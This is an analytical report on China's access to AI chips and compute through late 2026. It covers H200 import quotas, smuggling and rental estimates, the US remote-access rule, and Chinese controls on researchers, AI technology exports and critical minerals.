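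Chinese labs also design models that need less computing. The best-known method, the mixture of experts, divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word or fragment of a word. This reduces the computing needed for each answer and suits Huawei's large clusters, because spreading the parts over more chips leaves fewer on each. It improves China's relative position much less, since American labs can use the same methods and put the computing they save into larger models.

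### Why Beijing limits chips it could buy

Beijing has twice held back purchases of chips that Washington was willing to sell, first in 2025. Washington agreed that July to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and on 31 July the CAC summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In September the CAC reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's zero H20 sales in China for the quarter that ended in July, which Geopolitechs noted, are poor evidence of a boycott because American licences had not yet arrived.

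The second time was in 2026, with the much stronger H200. After months of delay, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July that they could buy some. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be under 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) reported that this was less than half of what they had asked for. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

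Many more H200s appear to have been in Hong Kong. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that Hong Kong, where they were to stay, can't power them. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the requirement to keep the chips off the mainland almost certainly came from Beijing. *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong* (Mark, 2026) relays a Reuters report from 5 November that 600,000 were there. Mark's blog is a weak source and Reuters relied on unnamed people, but if the figure is right, those chips have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026.

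Protecting Chinese chipmakers fits the 2026 evidence better than the other two likely motives, security and bargaining. Officials approved purchases when Huawei couldn't meet demand, and in amounts too small to take many of its customers. Analysts interviewed for *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

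Security fears are probably sincere, and they could explain why companies had to justify each order. They don't explain a numerical cap very well, because the danger from a hidden flaw depends more on where a chip is used than on how many China has. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records that are also slight evidence against these fears. A university with deep ties to the Chinese military would be unlikely to buy the H200 if security officials thought it was truly dangerous.

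The case for bargaining is weaker. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had said renewed Nvidia sales were needed in 2025 to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths and magnets. China's later refusal of the chips may have shown Washington that they were worth less than it thought. But the approvals of July 2026 followed no visible American concession on chips, and Washington had tightened its rules as recently as May. Trump may have reached a private understanding when he visited Beijing that month. Hsiao (2026), in *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*, connects the decision to both self-reliance and American leverage.

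If Washington licenses a better chip, China will most likely respond with an import quota, because a complete ban would hurt its labs too much and free imports would hurt Huawei. Long waiting times and price rises at Huawei should make the quota larger.

### Renting abroad and smuggling

Chinese companies also use foreign chips that never enter China. ChinaTalk estimates that they could access the equivalent of about a million H100s in foreign data centres, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That would be more than they got from any other single source by the end of 2025. The largest uncertainty is a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

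Such rental was generally legal until November 2026, although Washington had moved in May against purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as Stanciuc reported. Nvidia had also begun to limit its exposure, and in early November it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

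Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 for 2024, with a range from about 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity at random, and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents, with 90% of results between 176,000 and 565,000. The median had been 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, which shows how little evidence there is for these numbers. Court cases are best read as a minimum, since they cover only what investigators found.

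### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. That left three days to stock up after BIS filed it, compared with a month for the memory controls. The main terms come from the official text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and from a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

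- A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced American chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Linked data centres count together, and a data centre that starts to serve such customers later also needs a licence.
- Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, which means until 17 February 2027.
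- Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, is exempt.
- Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company.

The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000, which lowers the limit to about 220 chips, or three racks. A start-up can still rent enough chips for experiments, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia alone would have more than a hundred times the threshold.

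The rule falls short of a ban, because BIS will decide on each application separately. The exemption may also spare part of ByteDance's foreign computing, since recommending videos is its core business. Beijing has threatened countermeasures. How much the rule hurts won't be clear until early 2027, when operators learn whether they will get licences.

### Why Chinese labs give their models away

The chip shortage is a large part of why Chinese labs publish the weights of models that are so expensive to train. Whoever downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own hardware, so a lab can win users abroad without the chips to serve them. If reaching those users is the main motive, labs with little computing power of their own should publish most freely, and this is roughly what happens. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their leading models, while Alibaba, which has a large cloud business,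 has kept some of its biggest ones private.

A related benefit is that outside developers share the cost of development by finding faults, writing tools and adapting the models to different chips. Huawei also gains, because it learns early from the labs' published designs what its next chips must run. Epoch AI thinks this exchange could gradually improve Huawei's software, though the labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

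Open weights also let anyone check that a lab has a model of its own and that it performs as advertised, which matters to an unknown company looking for investors. This explains why new labs publish their weights, but it is a weaker explanation for established ones like DeepSeek, which has been world-famous since January 2025 and still publishes its weights.

State preference is the weakest explanation for why Chinese labs release open models, because Alibaba chooses which models to keep closed, and it couldn't do that under an order to publish. If labs release models mainly for commercial reach, a lab that gets enough chips to serve customers itself will be more tempted to keep its best model closed. More H200s or Ascends could then mean fewer open Chinese models.

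### A worked estimate of usable compute

China's usable compute is the number of chips it has made or obtained, multiplied by their performance and by the share in working use. The table below estimates this for the end of 2026 in H100 equivalents. Its figures for foreign chips are already converted. The last column shows how much the estimate changes when one input moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

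| Input | Low | Middle | High | Change in answer (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips made (millions) | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| H100s per Chinese chip | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Foreign chips bought legally (million H100s) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Smuggled chips (million H100s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Chips rented abroad (million H100s) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Share in working use | 60% | 75% | 90% | 1.1 |
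| **Usable compute (million H100s)** | **1.5** | **2.9** | **6.1** | |

The middle case is (4.3 × 0.35 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 1.0) × 0.75, or about 2.9 million.

The chip count adds this year's expected output from Huawei and Cambricon to ChinaTalk's totals for earlier years, with a 20% margin of error either way. On paper, the average Chinese chip has 0.44 times the performance of an H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance. Its specifications imply 77%, so the middle case cuts the 0.44 average by a fifth. Smuggling in 2026 is assumed to match 2025. The rental figure comes unchanged from ChinaTalk. Legal purchases include between 20,000 and 200,000 H200s but exclude those in Hong Kong.

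Nobody has directly measured what share of the chips in China is in use. Some may be idle, because new chips wait for buildings and power, and Nvidia doesn't service smuggled ones. Chinese totals for computing capacity provide a rough check. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the research firm IDC expected the official count to reach 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025. That is 58% of the capacity of the chips that ChinaTalk estimates were in China. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the same date, which would be 89% if the speaker meant 16-bit operations.

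The estimate depends most on the amount of smuggling and the share of chips in working use, and both are poorly known. Better figures for Huawei's output would narrow the range much less, although Huawei's output gets most of the attention. The extreme cases are unlikely because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. Even the high case is about a quarter of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone.

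If the November rule ended all foreign rental, the middle case would fall from 2.9 million to 2.1 million. Beijing could restore about 450,000, more than half of the loss, by letting the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland, assuming the same rate of use. It could do that much faster than SMIC or CXMT could expand. China is therefore likely to respond to strict enforcement by approving more imports in the months after 17 February 2027, even though this would look like a retreat from self-reliance.

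## Judging China's controls on researchers, data and AI technology

Beijing also tries to keep the AI knowledge China already has. During 2026 it tightened its control over researchers emigrating, users' data moving to foreign servers, and foreign companies buying start-ups along with their engineers' knowledge. These controls affect what Chinese labs can do and whom they can sell to, but forecasters who look only for retaliation tend to miss them because they rarely hurt the United States directly.

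Some of these measures are published law. For others, the only evidence is press reports.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on leaving and entering China | In force since 15 September | Published regulation |
| Travel approval for leading AI staff and some relatives | Reportedly in use | Press reports |
| Inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot over Claude | Outcome unknown | Press reports |
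| Ban on Meta's purchase of Manus | Issued in April, purchase abandoned in August | Official notice |
| Outbound investment rules | In force since 1 July | Published regulation |
| Registration before some technology exports | In force since 16 October | Published announcement |
| Export limits on 40 technologies | Draft, comments closed on 15 November | Published draft |

### Travel by AI researchers

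On 31 July 2026, the State Council issued rules on leaving and entering China, which took effect on 15 September. Press reports also say that leading AI staff and some of their relatives must get approval before they travel abroad. Forecasters should keep the two apart, because anyone can read the regulation, while the reported approvals may rest only on an official's instruction to an employer.

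Beijing could already stop individual researchers from leaving China. Since 2013, the Exit and Entry Administration Law has let central government departments bar citizens from going abroad if their trip might harm national security or national interests. The reported approval system would require researchers to get permission before they leave, rather than letting them go unless an official objects. Chinese officials and managers of state-owned companies have long had to hand in their passports and apply for each trip. The new step would be to extend such a system to engineers at private companies.

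If researchers' relatives do need approval to leave China, that suggests officials worry about emigration at least as much as about leaks. Keeping a researcher's family in China makes the researcher more likely to return, but doesn't stop them from revealing something at a conference.

Some labs probably require approval. Similar reports go back to early 2025, and the practice is familiar, takes few resources and is easy to impose without publishing anything. It is much less certain that every leading lab applies it in the same way. Outsiders can check indirectly using published conference programmes. It would support the reports if researchers from Chinese labs kept getting papers accepted but stopped presenting them in person, even in countries where they can easily get visas.

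"China will restrict AI researchers' travel" is a bad forecasting question because unpublished instructions could make it true without anyone being able to confirm it. A question that can be scored is whether the founder of DeepSeek or Moonshot will appear in person at an event in the United States before July 2027.

### Users' requests and foreign models

The CAC has reportedly been looking into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. A chatbot company that did this would show Claude's replies as its own. It might want to give better answers or to train its own models on the replies, and American complaints about distillation also concern this kind of training. The reports don't establish that either company passed requests to Claude.

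The CAC would have its own reasons to object. People paste contracts, medical records and program code into chatbots, and forwarding these to Claude sends them abroad. China's Data Security Law covers "important data", whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, and sets stricter rules for "core data", the most sensitive material. Companies must pass a CAC security assessment before sending important data abroad.

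Forwarding would also get around the limits on foreign AI services. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a chatbot that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a registration before it can serve the Chinese public. The CAC can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. American companies don't offer Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini in mainland China. A Chinese app that relayed Claude's answers would give the public access to a model that no Chinese regulator had examined.

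Washington and Beijing therefore have different reasons to oppose the same conduct. If the CAC punished DeepSeek, American officials might welcome it, and forecasters could mistake it for a Chinese concession. A quiet order to stop is more likely than a heavy penalty, because the Chinese government defends DeepSeek abroad. The CAC announced an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021 and fined it 8 billion yuan a year later, but Didi had just defied officials by listing its shares in New York.

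### The Manus case

Controls on people and data don't help much if a foreign buyer can take over the whole company. Manus made this problem concrete. It is an AI agent, a program that plans a task and carries it out by using other software, and it became famous in the spring of 2025. The magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), tells what happened next:

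- Summer 2025: Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore.
- December 2025: Meta announced that it was buying Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and planned to build its technology into products such as the Meta AI assistant.
- Within two weeks of the news, several Chinese ministries had started an investigation.
- April 2026: the office in the NDRC that reviews foreign investment for security prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.
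- August 2026: Manus announced that the acquisition was off and that it was an independent company again.

The choice of legal tool was surprising because security reviews of foreign investment exist for foreigners who buy into companies in China, and by then Manus was based in Singapore. Beijing treated the technology's origin as decisive. According to 荣, Manus developed its product in China, set up a shell company in Singapore and sold the package to a large American company. An institute at Fudan University mocked this as "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning that the company had washed off its Chinese origins.

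It is less clear why Meta gave way, since Chinese officials have little direct power over it. Many of Manus's people had ties to China that they could not risk losing, and Chinese advertisers brought in about 11% of Meta's revenue in 2024. Either could have been enough to make Meta back down, and both make the case an imperfect guide to what would happen with a buyer that earns nothing in China.

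The order to unwind the deal came about two weeks before a national policy document on AI agents. A policy summary, *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, reads the order as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive. One blocked deal was weak evidence for that in May, but the government confirmed it in October by proposing export limits on agents.

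The State Council's rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. In 荣's summary, they govern what companies do with their people and shares, while the technology export list defines which technology matters. A company that tried to repeat Manus's route would now probably have to deal with Chinese officials when it moved abroad, well before a foreign buyer appeared. Beijing may therefore publicly block fewer deals because fewer companies will attempt them. A forecaster who counts prohibitions could mistake this decline for weaker enforcement.

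The case also shows how slow this kind of response is. The ban took about four months and the reversal took four more. The case doesn't belong in a count of Chinese responses to US policy, because it followed a purchase by an American company rather than a decision by the American government.

### What Announcement No. 48 would control

China's main list of controlled technologies is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which dates from 2001. According to CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), technologies on the prohibited list may not leave China, and those on the much longer restricted list need official permission. The catalogue covers know-how, such as designs, methods and source code, while finished products fall under other rules.

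On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed export controls on 40 more technologies in Announcement No. 48. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. According to Xinhua's report of MOFCOM's explanation, they would prohibit the export of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict the export of AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities.

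Two more prohibited AI items are any large model trained on China's core data and any high-performing agent built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A model of any size trained on merely "important" data would be restricted rather than prohibited.

#### The tests for models

Most commercial models would come under the draft through one of three tests, which 荣 lists. MOFCOM would restrict the core technology of a large model if it meets any of them:

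- Training used at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 29,000 of them would need about 100 days to reach 10^26 operations. Few Chinese models probably reach that total today, because labs build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or fragment of a word). The compute for a model's main training run is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 2 trillion parameters may use only 50 billion of them for each token. It would need 10^26 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^10), or about 330 trillion tokens, to meet the compute test. Alibaba reported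 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Later training adds to the total, but probably not enough to close that gap.

The parameter test counts every parameter, used or not, so for now it covers more Chinese models than the compute test. This will change as clusters grow. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

The figure of 10^26 probably comes from the Biden administration's licensing system of January 2025, since abandoned, which used the same number to determine which closed models' weights needed a licence. A MOFCOM website carries a May 2025 Chinese translation of that rule. CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, prepared the translation in the hope that Chinese government departments would find it useful.

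The ranking test is the hardest to apply, because 荣 does not specify a league table and the result depends heavily on which one is used. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth place to twelfth when the tests changed, leaving no Chinese model in the top ten. If MOFCOM used that index, a foreign private company's decision to change its tests would have taken Moonshot's model off the Chinese list.

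#### The tests for agents, chips and clusters

An agent would be restricted if it reaches the required scale and reliability in any one of these abilities:

| Ability | Scale | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chains of at least 20 subtasks | Splits the task correctly 80% of the time and completes 90% of subtasks |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents at once | Takes no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85% consistency |
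| Using tools | At least 200 outside tools | Picks the right tool 90% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |

Although these numbers look exact, the result depends largely on who chooses the tasks, because almost any agent completes 90% of its subtasks if they are easy enough. Twenty subtasks is also not many for an agent of late 2026. 荣 thinks agent products from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) could all qualify.

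Another set of criteria covers agents that make decisions in real time. To meet it, an agent must either plan 20 steps ahead or run ten agents at once, react within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, and beat 90% of people at standard games. These criteria seem to describe software for a group of drones, but they might also describe the systems that Tencent and NetEase built to play video games.

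The draft covers design know-how for processors and memory that meet certain thresholds, such as manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below. This includes most of what Huawei, Cambricon and CXMT do, though they could still sell finished chips abroad. The draft also covers methods for linking and running clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete data centre of that size to a customer in the Gulf.

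#### What stays free

MOFCOM's basic question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. According to Xinhua's account of its answers, most ordinary business falls outside the controls. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces (APIs), and companies could install small versions on customers' devices. Anything already public, through an open release or a scientific paper, would also fall outside the controls.

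Some restricted exports would get an automatic licence, which MOFCOM promises to grant almost as soon as a company declares the export. These exports include new open releases, installation on the company's own cloud abroad, data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, chip manufacture in foreign factories, and joint research that uses foreign resources. A company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers.

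Even an automatic licence gives MOFCOM some control. The company has to tell the ministry in advance, and if the ministry later wanted to hold back a particular model, it could stop granting the licence automatically without writing a new list.

#### The registration duty and the missing final list

One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before they export any of the listed technologies, and this includes deals that had started but not finished by then. 商务部 names four situations in which they must do so:

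1. They transfer ownership of the technology abroad.
2. They license technology in China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner, or whoever controls that owner, becomes a foreign party.
4. MOFCOM specifically tells them to register.

The company reports who is receiving the technology, where, for what use and at roughly what price. The announcement doesn't mention an approval step or waiting period. On 22 October, six days after the duty began, 玉渊谭天, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster, wrote in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What is 'China's AI ban' about?") that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then completed open releases and licensing deals abroad. The account has an interest in making the process look painless and doesn't name its source, but both companies' releases are public, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

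No final list appears to have come out by early December 2026, which past revisions suggest isn't unusual. The ministries published a draft of the previous revision around 2 January 2025, according to The Beijing News, and adopted it on 15 July, according to CGTN's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). The revision before that took almost a year, from the end of December 2022 to 21 December 2023. At the pace of those two revisions, the new list would arrive between late April and early October 2027. A fair forecast is perhaps a 40% chance that it arrives by the end of April 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of October. The final list will very probably keep the exemptions for public technology and online services, because MOFCOM has explained them in such detail.

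The draft is also a useful check on anonymous reporting. In July, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* summarised reports of closed-door talks between MOFCOM, the NDRC and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options reportedly ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The reports correctly identified the lead ministry and the subject. The harshest option made the most striking news, but the published draft was much closer to the mildest. Anonymous reports about travel approvals may likewise be right that something is happening but less reliable about how strict it is.

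### Testing the draft on three models

Three existing models show how the tests and exemptions work together. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is over the limit, with more than 2 trillion parameters, and its weights are public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the limit, but its weights are closed. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, a fifth below the limit, and its weights are public under a very permissive licence. 荣 counts it among the world's top ten models, so it would be restricted despite its size if DeepSeek hadn't published it. But CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind the American frontier, so another ranking could place it outside the top ten.

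The table assumes that the draft becomes final unchanged and that none of these models learned from core or important data.

| Transfer | Kimi K3 | ERNIE 5.0 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners use the model through an app or API | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| A foreign company runs weights that are already public | No licence | Can't happen, weights are closed | No licence |
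| The developer publishes the weights of a new version | Automatic licence | Automatic licence | Automatic licence if the new version meets a test |
| The developer runs an unpublished version on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence | Automatic licence | Automatic licence if that version meets a test |
| The developer installs an unpublished version on a foreign customer's servers | Licence | Licence | Licence if that version meets a test |
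| The developer sells its unpublished training methods abroad | Licence | Licence | Licence if the model meets a test |
| A foreign company takes control of the developer | Licence | Licence | Licence if the model meets a test |

The entries for training methods require some interpretation. The exemption covers technology that has become public. Open-weight labs usually publish their weights and a technical report but keep their data and much of their code private. A buyer of Moonshot would be paying mostly for things it has never published, so releasing open weights would not free Moonshot to sell itself to Meta.

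The draft also restricts giving a model away less than selling it. Baidu would automatically get a licence to publish ERNIE 5.0 for anyone to download, but it would have to apply and wait to install the same model for a single bank in Dubai. Chinese labs already had commercial reasons to publish their weights, and this rule would add a small one.

### Why Beijing wants these controls

MOFCOM justifies the controls on security grounds, arguing that attackers could use some of these technologies against critical infrastructure and that AI has to stay under human control. This explains the prohibited items well, particularly malicious code and models trained on core data, but it explains the tests for large models poorly. MOFCOM proposes to approve open releases automatically and reserve its scrutiny for sales to individual customers. A government that mainly feared misuse would examine open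 releases most closely, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

The timing partly supports the idea that the draft was a response to Washington. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models, as Shenzhen's official trade bulletin noted on 22 June, and talks in Beijing about restricting Chinese models reportedly began the same month. But the bulletin reported on 6 July that Washington had withdrawn its export control order on Anthropic's main models, and the Chinese draft came out more than three months after that. The only difference in treatment between countries that Xinhua reported is easier terms for members of the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation. Also, 17 of the draft's 40 technologies are unrelated to AI.

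Chinese officials also reject the idea. In answers reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the spokesperson describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. In November, 环球时报's commentary *美国收紧对华AI芯片限制，中国为何反而打开技术大门？* (2026) ("America tightens AI chip limits on China, so why is China opening its technology doors?") maintained that China had not answered the American blockade with barriers of its own. That is too generous, since MOFCOM had proposed some bans and restrictions on technology exports four weeks earlier. The American order may well have sped up the draft, but it doesn't explain the draft's contents.

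Beijing can use the list for bargaining. In August 2020, weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added content recommendation technology to the list. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to hand over TikTok's algorithm, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. The new draft would give it the same power over any deal that involves a leading Chinese model. 荣 also thinks the list gives China bargaining chips in negotiations over global AI rules. Chan (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft came out while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. Still, the list's usefulness in bargaining doesn't show that it was written for that purpose, and the extensive consultations with research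 institutes, industry groups and leading companies suggest that Beijing intends to enforce it.

Fear of losing technology and the people who understand it explains more of these controls than any other motive. The registration duty applies when a foreign party takes control of a technology's owner, as happened with Manus. The tests for planning and tool use cover the kind of product Manus makes, while the model tests would not have covered it because Manus ran on other companies' models, including Claude. This motive also explains why the same document includes solar technology, since China leads the world in solar manufacturing. CSET drew a similar conclusion about the battery technologies that China added in 2025. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts also gave preventing an outflow of core technologies as a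 reason. The reported travel approvals would serve the same purpose, since researchers take much of a lab's knowledge with them when they leave.

How MOFCOM uses the list will help to distinguish these motives. If it delays open releases of models with strong hacking skills, security matters more than the draft suggests. If it publishes the final list within days of a new American restriction, or stops mentioning the list after an American concession, bargaining is a more likely motive. If it approves almost everything except foreign takeovers and sales of training methods, the main aim was to keep technology in China.

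### What the controls cost Chinese companies

The costs fall mostly on founders and investors. A start-up is worth more if Google or Meta might buy it, and after Manus nobody can count on such a sale. The loss is smaller than it would have been a few years ago, because Chinese AI companies can now raise large sums closer to home. 荣 reports that DeepSeek's latest funding round had grown to 100 billion yuan and that Moonshot planned to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Selling shares to foreigners shouldn't cause trouble under the draft as long as they don't gain control.

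Companies that sell to foreign governments, banks and hospitals also stand to lose. These customers often want a model on their own servers, and such sales would need a licence. Rivals that don't need one would have an advantage, especially if MOFCOM is slow to decide. Neither the announcement nor the existing catalogue sets out how MOFCOM would judge an application. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that companies' main concern was now clearer practical guidance. Large companies can hire people to handle licensing, but a small maker of agents might decide that selling abroad isn't worth the trouble.

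Travel approvals are meant to stop researchers from leaving China. If they are as common as reported, over several years they could also discourage researchers abroad from returning. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home has to consider whether she or her husband would be allowed to leave again. DeepSeek and Moonshot may see little effect at first because they recruit mainly in China.

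Founders can respond to these controls by going abroad earlier. Manus got into trouble because it had built its product in China before it moved. An engineer who starts a company in Singapore and writes its code there from the beginning has little that Beijing could call Chinese technology. Strict enforcement would then keep existing companies in China but lead some future founders to start abroad, and Beijing would have no deal to block because no technology would leave China.

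## Estimating the force of pressure through minerals and market access

China can also withhold things that foreign companies need, mainly refined minerals, ordinary chips and access to Chinese customers. A Chinese ban on sales to the American military remains in force. Carmakers have suffered the most visible damage so far, while American AI developers have hardly felt the pressure. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both how much damage a measure would do and whether the people it hurts could change American policy on AI.

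### Where the minerals go

The processors that train AI models are mostly silicon, and the leading chipmakers don't depend on China for it. The minerals whose supply China dominates go into the parts around the processor and into the machines that make it. Rare earths are seventeen metals with similar chemistry, several of which are used to make small, strong magnets.

| Material | Chips and data centres | Weapons and cars | China's share of world output |
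|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers for optical links, power-conversion chips | Radar | 99% of primary metal |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, some communication chips | Infrared lenses, solar cells for satellites | The largest, but no reliable figure |
| Antimony | Flame retardants in plastics, lead-acid backup batteries | Ammunition, car batteries | 36% of mining |
| Graphite | Backup batteries, parts for chipmaking furnaces | Electric car batteries | 82% of natural graphite mining, over 90% of refining |
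| Rare earths | Motors in disk drives, fans and chipmaking machines, coatings inside those machines | Electric motors, missiles, lasers | 60% of mining for magnets, over 90% of refining, almost 95% of magnets |

The gallium figure comes from *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a chapter of the yearly minerals survey by the US Geological Survey (USGS). The mining shares for antimony and graphite come from two other chapters, *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026) and *Graphite (Natural)* (Stewart, 2026). The rare earth shares come from *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which follows the same markets for its member governments.

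China owes this position to refining more than to geology. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) found that China's share of world reserves ranges from 20% to 52%, depending on the mineral. Bauxite contains only about 50 parts per million of gallium, which refineries recover while turning bauxite into alumina for aluminium. A country without a large alumina industry therefore can't just open a gallium mine. To make rare-earth magnets, companies have to concentrate the ore, separate the metals from one another in a long series of chemical baths, turn the oxides into metal and make the metal into magnets. Mining ore in the United States doesn't reduce American dependence on China if the ore goes there for separation.

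A lesser-known Chinese export control, on indium phosphide, may be the one most closely tied to AI. Since February 2025 China has required export licences for this material, which is used to make the lasers in many of the fastest links between AI servers. AXT, a Californian company that is among the main suppliers of indium phosphide wafers, makes them in Beijing.

### How the controls work

Most of China's mineral controls are licensing requirements for dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses). The exporter tells the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) what it wants to ship, who will use it and for what, and the ministry normally has 45 working days to decide. It can grant a general licence that covers repeated shipments, but it can also ask for more documents or approve only part of an order. MOFCOM can therefore cut supply without announcing anything, and outsiders have trouble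 telling retaliation from slow paperwork. Stan (2026) reports in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that American officials were complaining in November 2026 that magnets were arriving too slowly.

MOFCOM can also remove the deadline for its licensing decisions, as it did for exports to 20 Japanese organisations that it put on a watch list on 29 June 2026. Exporters to them now need an individual licence, a risk report and a written promise that the goods won't strengthen Japan's military, as the law firm CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* explains. MOFCOM put another 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list, which bars them from buying any Chinese dual-use items.

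MOFCOM's December 2024 announcement has two clauses. The first bans dual-use exports to American military users. The second is blunter, banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer "in principle" and imposing stricter checks on graphite. China has suspended the second clause until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The military clause stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), though reports that China has "lifted" the ban usually omit this.

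China's newest tool targets companies that try to avoid its other tools. Under rules of 22 June 2026, MOFCOM can investigate a foreign company that disrupts normal business with Chinese partners or threatens the security of China's supply chains. It can then restrict the company's trade and investment and bar its staff from China. In theory, an American manufacturer could become a target for dropping a Chinese magnet supplier to reduce its risk.

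China's mineral export controls cover a growing list of goods but little trade. The number of mineral tariff codes under control has tripled since 2023, according to the IEA, and USGS counts 14 minerals whose export to the United States China restricts. Yet *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, values the restricted exports at a little over $11 billion in 2025, about 0.3% of China's total exports. Beijing therefore risks little income when it tightens licensing.

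### The October 2025 rules

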